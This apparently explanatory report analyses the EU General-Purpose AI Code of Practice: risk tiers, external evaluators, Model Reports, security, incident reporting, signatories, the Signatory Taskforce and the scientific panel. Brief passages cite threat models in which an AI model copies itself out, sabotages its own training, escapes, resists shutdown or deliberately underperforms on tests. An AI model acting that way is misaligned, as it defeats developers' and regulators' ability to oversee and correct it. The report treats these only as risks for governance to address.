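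Outside evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. The Code gives them a right to "adequate" access, time and computing power, which may include access to the model's internal workings and a version with few safeguards. It does not define what is adequate in a given case. After release, the company must give free access to an adequate number of evaluators, whom it selects using criteria it publishes. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

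The AI Office has begun to specify who qualifies as an independent external evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The resulting report, published in October, gives the Office's current views and leaves it free to change them. A scoring system would make it harder for a company to appoint a friendly evaluator, or to reject all the qualified ones and then claim it had found none. It would not change the evaluator's role, because the company still decides what to do with the findings.

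### Who sets the level of acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define its own risk tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For a risk the company has identified itself, it can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the framework it adopted under the Code, contains a typical set of risk tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is in the second tier if it gives a person with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is in the third tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

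The company must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether it may release a model, since a tier alone does not settle this. It must also include a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but sets no figure for it and no maximum probability of a disaster.

Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers, but developers can use purely qualitative judgement to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of companies' frameworks, overstates this when it says the measure requires "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

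Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google also considers the additional risk from releasing a model likely to be low if competitors offer similarly capable models with few safeguards. That is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But Measure 4.1 does not rule out this reasoning, and if every company adopts it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

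### Two frameworks on manipulation

The published frameworks of Google and OpenAI differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. Google added this risk to its framework in September 2025 and told Axios that it had developed new tests for it, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the April 2026 version, manipulation has a critical capability level, Google's term for an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Google tests a new model for signs that it is approaching that level before its first release. If the model has reached it, Google can release the model to the public only after judging that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

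OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none for manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage. It argues that measures such as monitoring after release often work better against influence operations than tests beforehand.

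OpenAI's argument has some merit. A propaganda campaign depends on accounts, audiences and persistence, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory test, and a company can watch for campaigns among its users. But monitoring begins only after the model is released, and it does not help if someone runs a stolen copy elsewhere.

The argument also does not fit the Code, which OpenAI signed. The Code requires tiers for four named risks, including manipulation, and allows other criteria only for other risks. It also requires an estimate of probability and severity for every identified risk. Judging by its public summary, OpenAI meets neither requirement, though the unredacted framework it must give the AI Office may contain more.

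Google's single level satisfies the Code's wording better, but this doesn't prove that its models are safer. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a company could easily meet that requirement by setting a level so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Deciding to proceed and reporting it

If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. If it finds them unacceptable, or expects them to become so soon, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict its use, withdraw it or recall it. This is a real commitment, and it covers further development as well as release. But the company judges the risks itself, so it never has to stop if it always finds them acceptable.

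The company also largely chooses its own safeguards. The Code gives examples, such as cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. It requires the safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the release date, 3 May in this example, describing how it applied its framework to this model. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must also describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security laws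 require.

If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the wider risk landscape. Either way, the AI Office might not see the justification until the day the model is released to the public. The Code has the company notify the Office after deciding to proceed and doesn't require prior approval.

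The company must update the report whenever something, such as a major new ability or an incident, seriously undermines its justification. For its most capable models it must also send an update at least every six months. One exception is when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) have not changed. OpenAI's framework applies this exception when capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention propensities or affordances. Under that wording, OpenAI could skip an update after giving a model powerful new tools, unless it thought the change undermined its original justification.

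The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it decides for itself whether publication is necessary. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Some companies still publish a lot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI's published framework also serves as the one required by California's frontier AI law, so some of what European readers can see may be public because of rules made outside the EU.

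### Security

The Code is most specific about protecting the model from theft. The company defines a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include at least insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with strong equipment but no prior access, who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Insiders include the model itself, in case it tries to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its own training.

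Under the Code, the company must keep a register of every place where it stores the model's parameters, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, check access rights at least every six months and carry out background checks on staff who can access the parameters. The company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains why in the Model Report.

The Code's minimum security requirement does not explicitly include protection against foreign intelligence services. It does require protection against "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects an attack by a state. Developers of the world's most advanced models would find it hard to argue that no state is interested. A company may skip the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

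### Incidents

After release, the company has to watch for serious incidents, using sources such as user feedback, media and police reports, and research papers. The Code sets a deadline for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

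| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

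These periods apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The first report describes what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years.

The company has little discretion over these deadlines, but it has some over when they start to run. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never know which model was involved, and the company will know only if it monitors its users well. A company with poor monitoring will therefore have fewer incidents to report. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents, to the company or directly to the AI Office where such channels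 exist.

### How open wording gets filled in

Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for managing these risks. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The company must allocate them across its organisation "as suitable" for its structure.

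The Code also presumes that the following division of responsibilities is sufficient, if it is appropriate for the model's risks. A board committee or independent body provides oversight. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors this work and must not run research or products. A head of internal audit or similar figure reports to the board on whether the system works. This is close to what banks do, and it prevents the person who wants to launch a model from being the only one to judge its dangers.

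When companies organise themselves differently, the words "suitable" and "appropriate" matter a great deal. OpenAI, for example, gives risk oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is legally the provider of its models in the EU. It also presents material changes to its framework to a safety committee at the OpenAI Foundation. The Code's wording does not settle whether a subsidiary's board can effectively oversee research and release decisions made in the United States.

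On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure as a court would interpret a law, considering its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the measure with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to derive priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

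The report thus supplies content that the chairs left open, without going through the plenary or a new draft. It can't amend the Code, and a signatory can argue for another reading. But a recital of the safety chapter requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Whether or not a report of this kind counts as such guidance, a company that departed from the checklist would be wise to prepare an explanation.

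The clarification came more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began, so companies had to set up their structures without it. GovAI, an outside group, offers nine recommendations on how companies can meet the Code's general requirements for biological risk, such as linking each capability threshold to a specific response. Some of these depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

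### Is this self-regulation?

Under the Code, each company chooses the tests, defines the risk tiers, sets the safety margin and then judges its own results. A signatory can therefore follow every procedure and still release a model that another signatory would have held back. In November 2026, three organisations, joined by two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU must become able to verify those declarations.

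Some of the Code's content also came from industry. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic said that the required frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator may sensibly adopt a practice that works, but a company that already had such a policy needed to change less than one that did not.

Defenders reply that any fixed threshold would soon be outdated. Anthropic wanted both public visibility into safety practices and "private sector agility". Companies' thresholds do seem to change quickly. Google DeepMind, for example, published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

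In their statement on the final text, the chairs said they had assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates pointed to hundreds of models above it within a few years. They recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

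A company's choice is also not final. The Code recognises in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A company has to put its reasons in writing, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand more information and test a model itself, an outside check that pure self-regulation lacks.

This second point is stronger. The speed of change is a good reason to keep numbers out of a text that takes a year to negotiate, but not to let each company choose its own. The AI Office could publish minimum tiers for the four named risks and revise them as models improve, much as it is now working out a scoring system for evaluators. The practical obstacle is a shortage of expert staff. The chairs found the Office's staff exceptional but too few, and said that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted the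 unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people.

Only the AI Office is entitled to see the unredacted framework of every company that signed the safety chapter, so it can see where one company accepts a risk that another would not. It could start by asking OpenAI for its tiers on manipulation.

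## Signatories, refusers and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office automatically receives these frameworks only from companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Most large American developers have signed the Code, but Meta has refused, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and no leading Chinese developer has signed.

### What a signature does

A provider signs by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers signal their "intent to adhere" to the Code by signing. This commitment is looser than a contract because the Code has no penalties of its own and a signatory can withdraw at any time.

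The main benefit of signing is a more predictable regulator. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a company has properly tested a model for cyberattack risks. If the company has signed, the Office can compare its Model Report with the measures in the safety chapter, which the company knows in advance. If it hasn't signed, the Office must first find out what the company did and then decide whether that satisfies the brief, general wording of Article 55.

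Signing may also lower a fine, at least for a company that has tried to keep its commitments. But the Act does not specify whether commitments raise or lower a fine, and a company that promised a safeguard and quietly dropped it could look worse than one that never promised it. For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum fine is €4.5 billion, so a 10% reduction would save it €450 million.

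The European Commission also promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. In its FAQ, it gives the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place, and offers help in catching up.

This leniency gave signatories less than it appears to, because the AI Office could not yet fine anyone, whether they had signed or not. Companies that had not signed may also have benefited from a lenient approach. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the Office's approach during that year "very cooperative" and did not limit the remark to signatories. The promise mainly assured signatories that the Office would not later hold early lapses against them.

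A provider that opts out of individual chapters loses the benefits only for those chapters. A provider without a systemic-risk model can also volunteer for the safety chapter, but it must specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

### What a refuser has to do instead

A provider that does not sign the Code must tell the AI Office what it has done to comply with the AI Act and explain why that is enough. In its FAQ, the Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. For instance, a company that tests its models only in-house would compare this with the Code's requirement for external evaluators and explain why its own tests are just as good.

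The AI Office therefore uses the Code to assess even companies that rejected it. According to Mätzler, when the office sent its first information requests in August 2026, it expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The legal standard is still Articles 53 and 55, so a company that refused to sign can argue that a particular measure goes beyond what the Act requires, but it has to make that argument to an office that starts from the Code.

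The Commission also warns refusers that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically want more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model after release.

### Who has signed

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter:

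- **Large American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **European developers and technology companies:** Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, Open Hippo, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer appears to have joined by early December. Apple, which the AI Office had invited to the provider workshops, is not on the list either, though its absence has attracted much less attention than Meta's.

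The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 on the first day, with xAI counted separately.

| Date | Names besides xAI | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| February 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA join; re-inventa appears and Re-AuditIA disappears |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Eight small organisations disappear; AI Studio Delta joins |
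| 9 September 2026 | 21 | No change |

The February figure comes from the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), which counted 29 signatories including xAI. This matches an undated copy of the European Commission's page, which lists 28 names besides xAI. The eight that had gone by August were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

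The Commission's page gives no reason why the eight organisations are no longer listed. They may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed organisations that did not develop models. They may also still be signatories, since the Commission publishes a signature only if the company agrees. It seems most likely that the AI Office removed them before enforcement began, because all eight are small and none is known for developing a large model. The Code was also open to "potential future" providers, so a firm with no model could sign it for publicity. The drop from 28 to 21 therefore does not show that developers were losing faith in the Code.

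Readers also cannot tell from the list how many companies have accepted the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha told the AI Office in July 2025 that it would endorse only the transparency and copyright chapters. The company had moved away from building the most advanced models, so the safety chapter no longer applied to it. The Commission still lists Aleph Alpha without a note. Only xAI has one, probably because the chapters it left out cover duties that it does have.

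### Why companies signed or refused

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, a week after the Commission published it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

The second objection has some basis, since the Act does not expressly require external evaluators. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, because a company that refuses to sign knows less about what the AI Office will accept than one that signs. Meta may have meant that written commitments create new legal risks, for example in copyright cases, which would particularly worry a company that had trained a model on an archive of pirated books.

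Meta has signed a separate EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated material. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission counted 266 signatories to that code, including Getty Images, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. Labelling a picture is a much narrower task than justifying the release of a frontier model, so it is consistent to sign one code and not the other. But Meta's signature suggests that it objects more to the contents of the general-purpose Code than to codes of practice as a way of regulating.

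xAI's choice is more surprising, because it accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two short ones. When it announced this at the end of July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety, but called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This fits the pattern in the drafting, where industry had also resisted most strongly on copyright.

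Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, Alphabet, acknowledged that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he was still concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". His specific worries included copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

Aleph Alpha was more enthusiastic, perhaps because it does not need to follow the safety chapter. In *A Signature and a Stance*, the company says it helped shape the Code at the AI Office's invitation, and it praises the Code's transparency and proportionality.

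The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, do not seem to have explained publicly why they have not signed. The Act applies to them if they place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 53 exempts open models from some obligations, so developers that release them have less to gain from the Code, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

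### Costs and benefits

| | Signing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Follow the measures in the Code | Choose other means and justify them |
| Requests from the AI Office | Mainly about adherence to the Code | Possibly more of them, and more detailed |
| Safety reports | A framework and Model Reports, on the Code's timetable | Whatever the company can defend under Article 55 |
| External evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Not expressly required |
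| Fines | The Commission takes the company's commitments into account | No commitments to take into account |
| Interpreting the Code | A seat on the Signatory Taskforce | Public consultations |
| Changing course | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The day after the Code was published, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argued that without improvements "signatories remain at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories", according to Stieffatre in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. CCIA also complained that the copyright section had "worsened", which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' decision to drop the measure on third-party datasets.

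CCIA is right that signatories take on specific duties that refusers can try to avoid. Whether this leaves signatories worse off depends on what they were already doing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so under its safety chapter they mostly had to extend and document what they already did. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly set out how its work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company that sells AI to European businesses can show such a document to its customers, who have their own compliance to consider.

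Amazon and Google signed despite their association's warning. Their decision to sign is better evidence of how they saw the benefits and drawbacks than a press statement made while the companies were still deciding.

The option to sign later, shown in the last row of the table, weakens the incentive to sign. The Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before August 2025, but it set no deadline. A company can wait to see how strictly the AI Office treats refusers and sign if staying out becomes too difficult. Until then, it mainly gives up its seat on the Taskforce.

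### Did developers have a veto over the text?

Participants in the drafting worried that the Commission needed the big developers' signatures so badly that those companies could dictate the text. The concessions on copyright and discrimination give that worry some support.

No single company could veto the Code. The Commission published it, found it adequate and now uses it to judge all developers, even though Meta refused to sign. The number of signatures does not affect the adequacy assessment, so in principle the Code could have passed with none.

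Google had objected to mandatory external assessment, but it signed the Code even though the chairs kept that requirement. A threat to refuse works only if the company would rather not sign, and Google evidently preferred to sign despite a requirement it disliked.

The companies had considerable leverage as a group. If OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all refused to sign, the Code would have kept its legal standing, but the AI Office would have had to assess each of them separately with very few staff. Their refusal would also have publicly humiliated the Commission shortly before the duties took effect. The drafters therefore had good reason to avoid provisions that would drive away several large developers at once.

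This may help explain why industry won more on copyright than on external evaluation. Nearly every developer trains on other people's work, so copyright was a plausible reason for many of them to refuse together. A company that already employed outside testers had less reason to oppose a rule requiring them. The available evidence fits this explanation but cannot confirm it.

### Do refusers escape scrutiny?

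The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. In practice, the main difference is whether the developer or the AI Office has to act first. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must send the Office its framework, a report for each new model and regular updates. The Act requires both signatories and refusers to notify the Commission of such a model and report serious incidents, but the Office may have to ask refusers for much of the other information.

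In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. It published no benchmarks to support this, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Developers could use the model through Meta's programming interface, but Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (the model's parameters), which would let anyone run a copy.

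Constantin considers whether Muse Wonder is genuinely open the decisive question for Meta's duties in Europe, because genuinely open models are exempt from some of the documentation required by Article 53. Openness probably matters less than that, because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Meta itself has said that Muse Wonder matches the most advanced models. If Meta is right, it must provide the full documentation and meet the safety duties in Article 55, whether or not it publishes the weights.

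A signatory releasing the same model would have had to send the AI Office a Model Report and, unless an exception applied, arrange an outside evaluation. Meta, which did not sign, can document its assessment another way and argue that internal testing was enough. The AI Office can reject that argument, but must first find the time to examine it.

Developers that refuse to sign the Code are still bound by the law, though they do avoid some routine disclosure. The AI Office has said it may ask them more questions, but it is not yet publicly known whether this makes up the difference. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for details of safety incidents, so signing doesn't exempt a company from such questions. This doesn't show that refusers face less scrutiny, since OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies that had had the incidents.

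### The Signatory Taskforce

On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Office chairs it, and any signatory may join. Most have done so, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). MLex's *AI model developers see EU launch task force* reports that the members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

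A published handbook, the Vademecum, contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year, and the AI Office calls the meetings on its own initiative or at the members' request. Members discuss how to carry out their commitments, as well as new research and technical developments, and the AI Office tells them what it expects. They may comment on guidance that the Office is preparing, though this does not replace its formal public consultations. The Taskforce may also gather views from outsiders.

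The Taskforce has met much more often than it has to. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, came less than six months after the announcement and dealt with three substantive matters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The AI Office first explained how companies can learn about a released model's risks by studying how it is used. It presented this as a complement to testing before release. That gives only limited support to OpenAI's approach to manipulation, which relies heavily on monitoring after release.

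The second topic was "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern what a company may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code does not rule out this kind of reasoning, which also appears in Google DeepMind's framework, so the AI Office used the Taskforce here to narrow what the text had left open.

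The third topic was copyright. Signatories have to let rightsholders find out which web crawlers they use and how these respect robots.txt and other opt-outs. They should also offer automatic notifications when this information changes, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### Where civil society comes in

Authors and publishers have an interest in how companies carry out that last duty, but they have no seat on the Taskforce, and digital rights groups, independent evaluators and academics don't either. The plenary had admitted such groups, but all Taskforce members are companies or organisations that have signed as providers.

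The AI Office modelled the Signatory Taskforce on the taskforce for the EU's code on disinformation, and membership in both depends on signing the relevant code. Fact-checkers and civil society groups signed the disinformation code alongside the platforms, so they had a place in its taskforce. But only current or prospective providers of general-purpose AI can sign the Code of Practice, so those groups cannot join the Signatory Taskforce.

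Outsiders can see the list of members and short summaries of the meetings, from which the AI Office may omit commercially confidential matters. CADE's two accounts of the July meeting show how little outsiders learn from this. One describes a marginal-risk clause as being about advancing a model's capabilities in response to competitors, while the other describes it as being about changing the company's approach to safety. Neither reports what any company said on either point, so readers learn the AI Office's position but cannot tell whether members accepted it or whether it had been stricter before the meeting.

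The AI Office also interprets the Code outside the Taskforce. It brought in outside experts for its work on external evaluators, and anyone can read and disagree with the European Commission's October report on responsibility for risk. The Office still holds public consultations, at least for formal guidance.

Civil society is represented in a different body, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes both commercial and non-commercial interests. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs, according to Uuk: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. The AI Office reported to members on its enforcement work, and members then discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second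 meeting* is the official notice.

The Forum gives critics of the Code regular access to the AI Office, and one of them now co-chairs the Forum. But it has to cover the whole AI Act and had met only twice by mid-November, by which time the Taskforce had spent months on the Code's individual measures. The most detailed and regular discussion of what the Code requires in practice seems to take place in the Taskforce, which has no civil society members, though not all interpretation has moved there.

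Companies will discuss a weakness in their safeguards more frankly if their critics and competitors' customers are not listening. That justifies closed discussion of security details, but hardly of what a copyright measure means. The existing rules allow the Taskforce to gather outside views, so the AI Office could invite rightsholders to sessions on copyright measures. It could also publish members' questions about the text, along with its own answers, without naming the companies.

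### How the Code will change

According to its FAQ, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It may also arrange an earlier update in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and may propose a "streamlined" process for this. Between updates it can issue guidance, which changes how companies read the Code but not its text.

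The AI Office will share any updated text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign it. The FAQ does not provide for another plenary, independent chairs or a public consultation on the changes. The Office may well organise all three, as it did the first time, but it has promised a role only to signatories.

Because a new version of the Code will need new signatures, the companies will also regain some of their old leverage. If the AI Office wants to add minimum risk tiers, for example, a signatory can decline the new version or withdraw from the Code. The FAQ leaves open whether a company that declines could keep relying on the old version. If it could, the Office might have to supervise different companies under different versions, with the strictest rules applying to the most cautious companies.

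The Office will negotiate from a stronger position than the chairs had in 2025. It can now fine a company that leaves the Code and fails to comply by other means, and it will have seen two years of frameworks and reports from the companies that stayed. Leniency toward Meta and the other refusers before the review would weaken that position, because signatories would have less reason to accept a stricter text.

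## The scientific panel of independent experts

The AI Office needs people with the expertise to judge whether a company has tested a model properly. Article 68 of the AI Act therefore provides for a panel of independent scientists to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI. The European Commission, which receives the panel's advice, also wrote most of the rules under which the panel works, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

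### Size, quotas and independence

The Commission appointed 60 members to the panel, the maximum allowed. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

Each EU country should have at least one national on the panel and may have at most three. The same applies to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. People from these 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The minimum of one per country does not apply if nobody suitable applies or if meeting it would leave a gap in the panel's expertise.

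During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees of providers can join. Applicants declare their jobs, consultancy, advisory posts and research funding from the previous five years on the application form, as well as their current investments. The Commission must publish these declarations of interest, whereas it had said only that it might publish those of the Code's chairs.

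Members are paid only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. Preparing a warning on their own initiative is therefore unpaid, though the Commission covers travel expenses.

The AI Office also runs the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Commission's in-house research service. The Commission assigns members to tasks after consulting the panel's chair. It appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. The members adopt their own rules of procedure, but only with the secretariat's agreement.

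### A late start

The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The areas listed in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) include testing models, cyberattacks and measuring training compute. Two of the areas mention fundamental rights, but none mentions copyright.

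The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then the duties in Articles 53 and 55 had applied for ten months without a panel to warn the AI Office about a model. The delay did limited harm while the Commission could not yet penalise anyone, but it left the members only two months to organise themselves before enforcement began.

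### The panel's tasks

Article 68 gives the panel four main kinds of work:

- advising the AI Office on which models are general-purpose and which carry systemic risk;
- helping to develop evaluation methods, benchmarks and other tools;
- warning the AI Office about systemic risks;
- supporting the national authorities that enforce other parts of the Act, if they ask for help.

A national authority has to send its request for the panel's help through the AI Office, which decides within two weeks whether the help is necessary. The Commission can also appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

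The Code's chairs expected hundreds of models to pass the threshold for systemic risk within a few years. If that happens, advice on classification will matter more. The panel can advise the Commission on which of these models deserve attention, and on dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### A qualified alert, step by step

The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground helps to catch models that a provider has failed to report, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 113*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text).

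Suppose a company releases a model in February 2027 for anyone to download. It calculates that training took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, so it does not notify the Commission. Three panel members try the model and find it about as good at breaking into computer networks as the most advanced models. Both grounds for a qualified alert to the AI Office could apply.

The three can start preparing an alert immediately, without permission from the AI Office. They suspect the company has undercounted its training compute, but they would need its records to check. The panel cannot demand these records itself, so a rapporteur, the member the Commission has put in charge of a task, must ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. At least 20 members, a third of the panel, must authorise this. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the records and that the request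 goes no further than necessary.

When the rapporteur requests records, the AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. For example, the rapporteur might ask on 1 March, the Office agree on 15 March, and the records arrive on 5 April. Only the rapporteur and the contributors (normally two) may see the records, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members have to vote on the alert without seeing these records, which may be its main evidence.

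An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The Commission's draft had required a larger, qualified majority. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute objected that this was too much for a warning with no automatic consequences, and the final regulation has the lower threshold. Getting 31 busy people to agree could still take time, but the panel may adopt a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing.

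Suppose the panel approves the alert on 12 April and sends it through a secure online system the same day. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include evidence that panel members gathered themselves.

The AI Office then has two weeks, until 26 April, to decide what to do. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. If the Office asks on 20 April and receives the information on 4 May, the new deadline is 18 May. By then, eleven weeks have passed since the rapporteur asked for the records, and people have been able to download the model throughout. The panel could have saved five of those weeks by relying on its own tests, since Article 90 requires only a reason to suspect a risk.

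If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. It can then request information from the company, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. Three panel members advise on the chosen step. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which makes the company subject to the duties in Article 55.

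The Office can also close the alert and do nothing.

### What the panel cannot do

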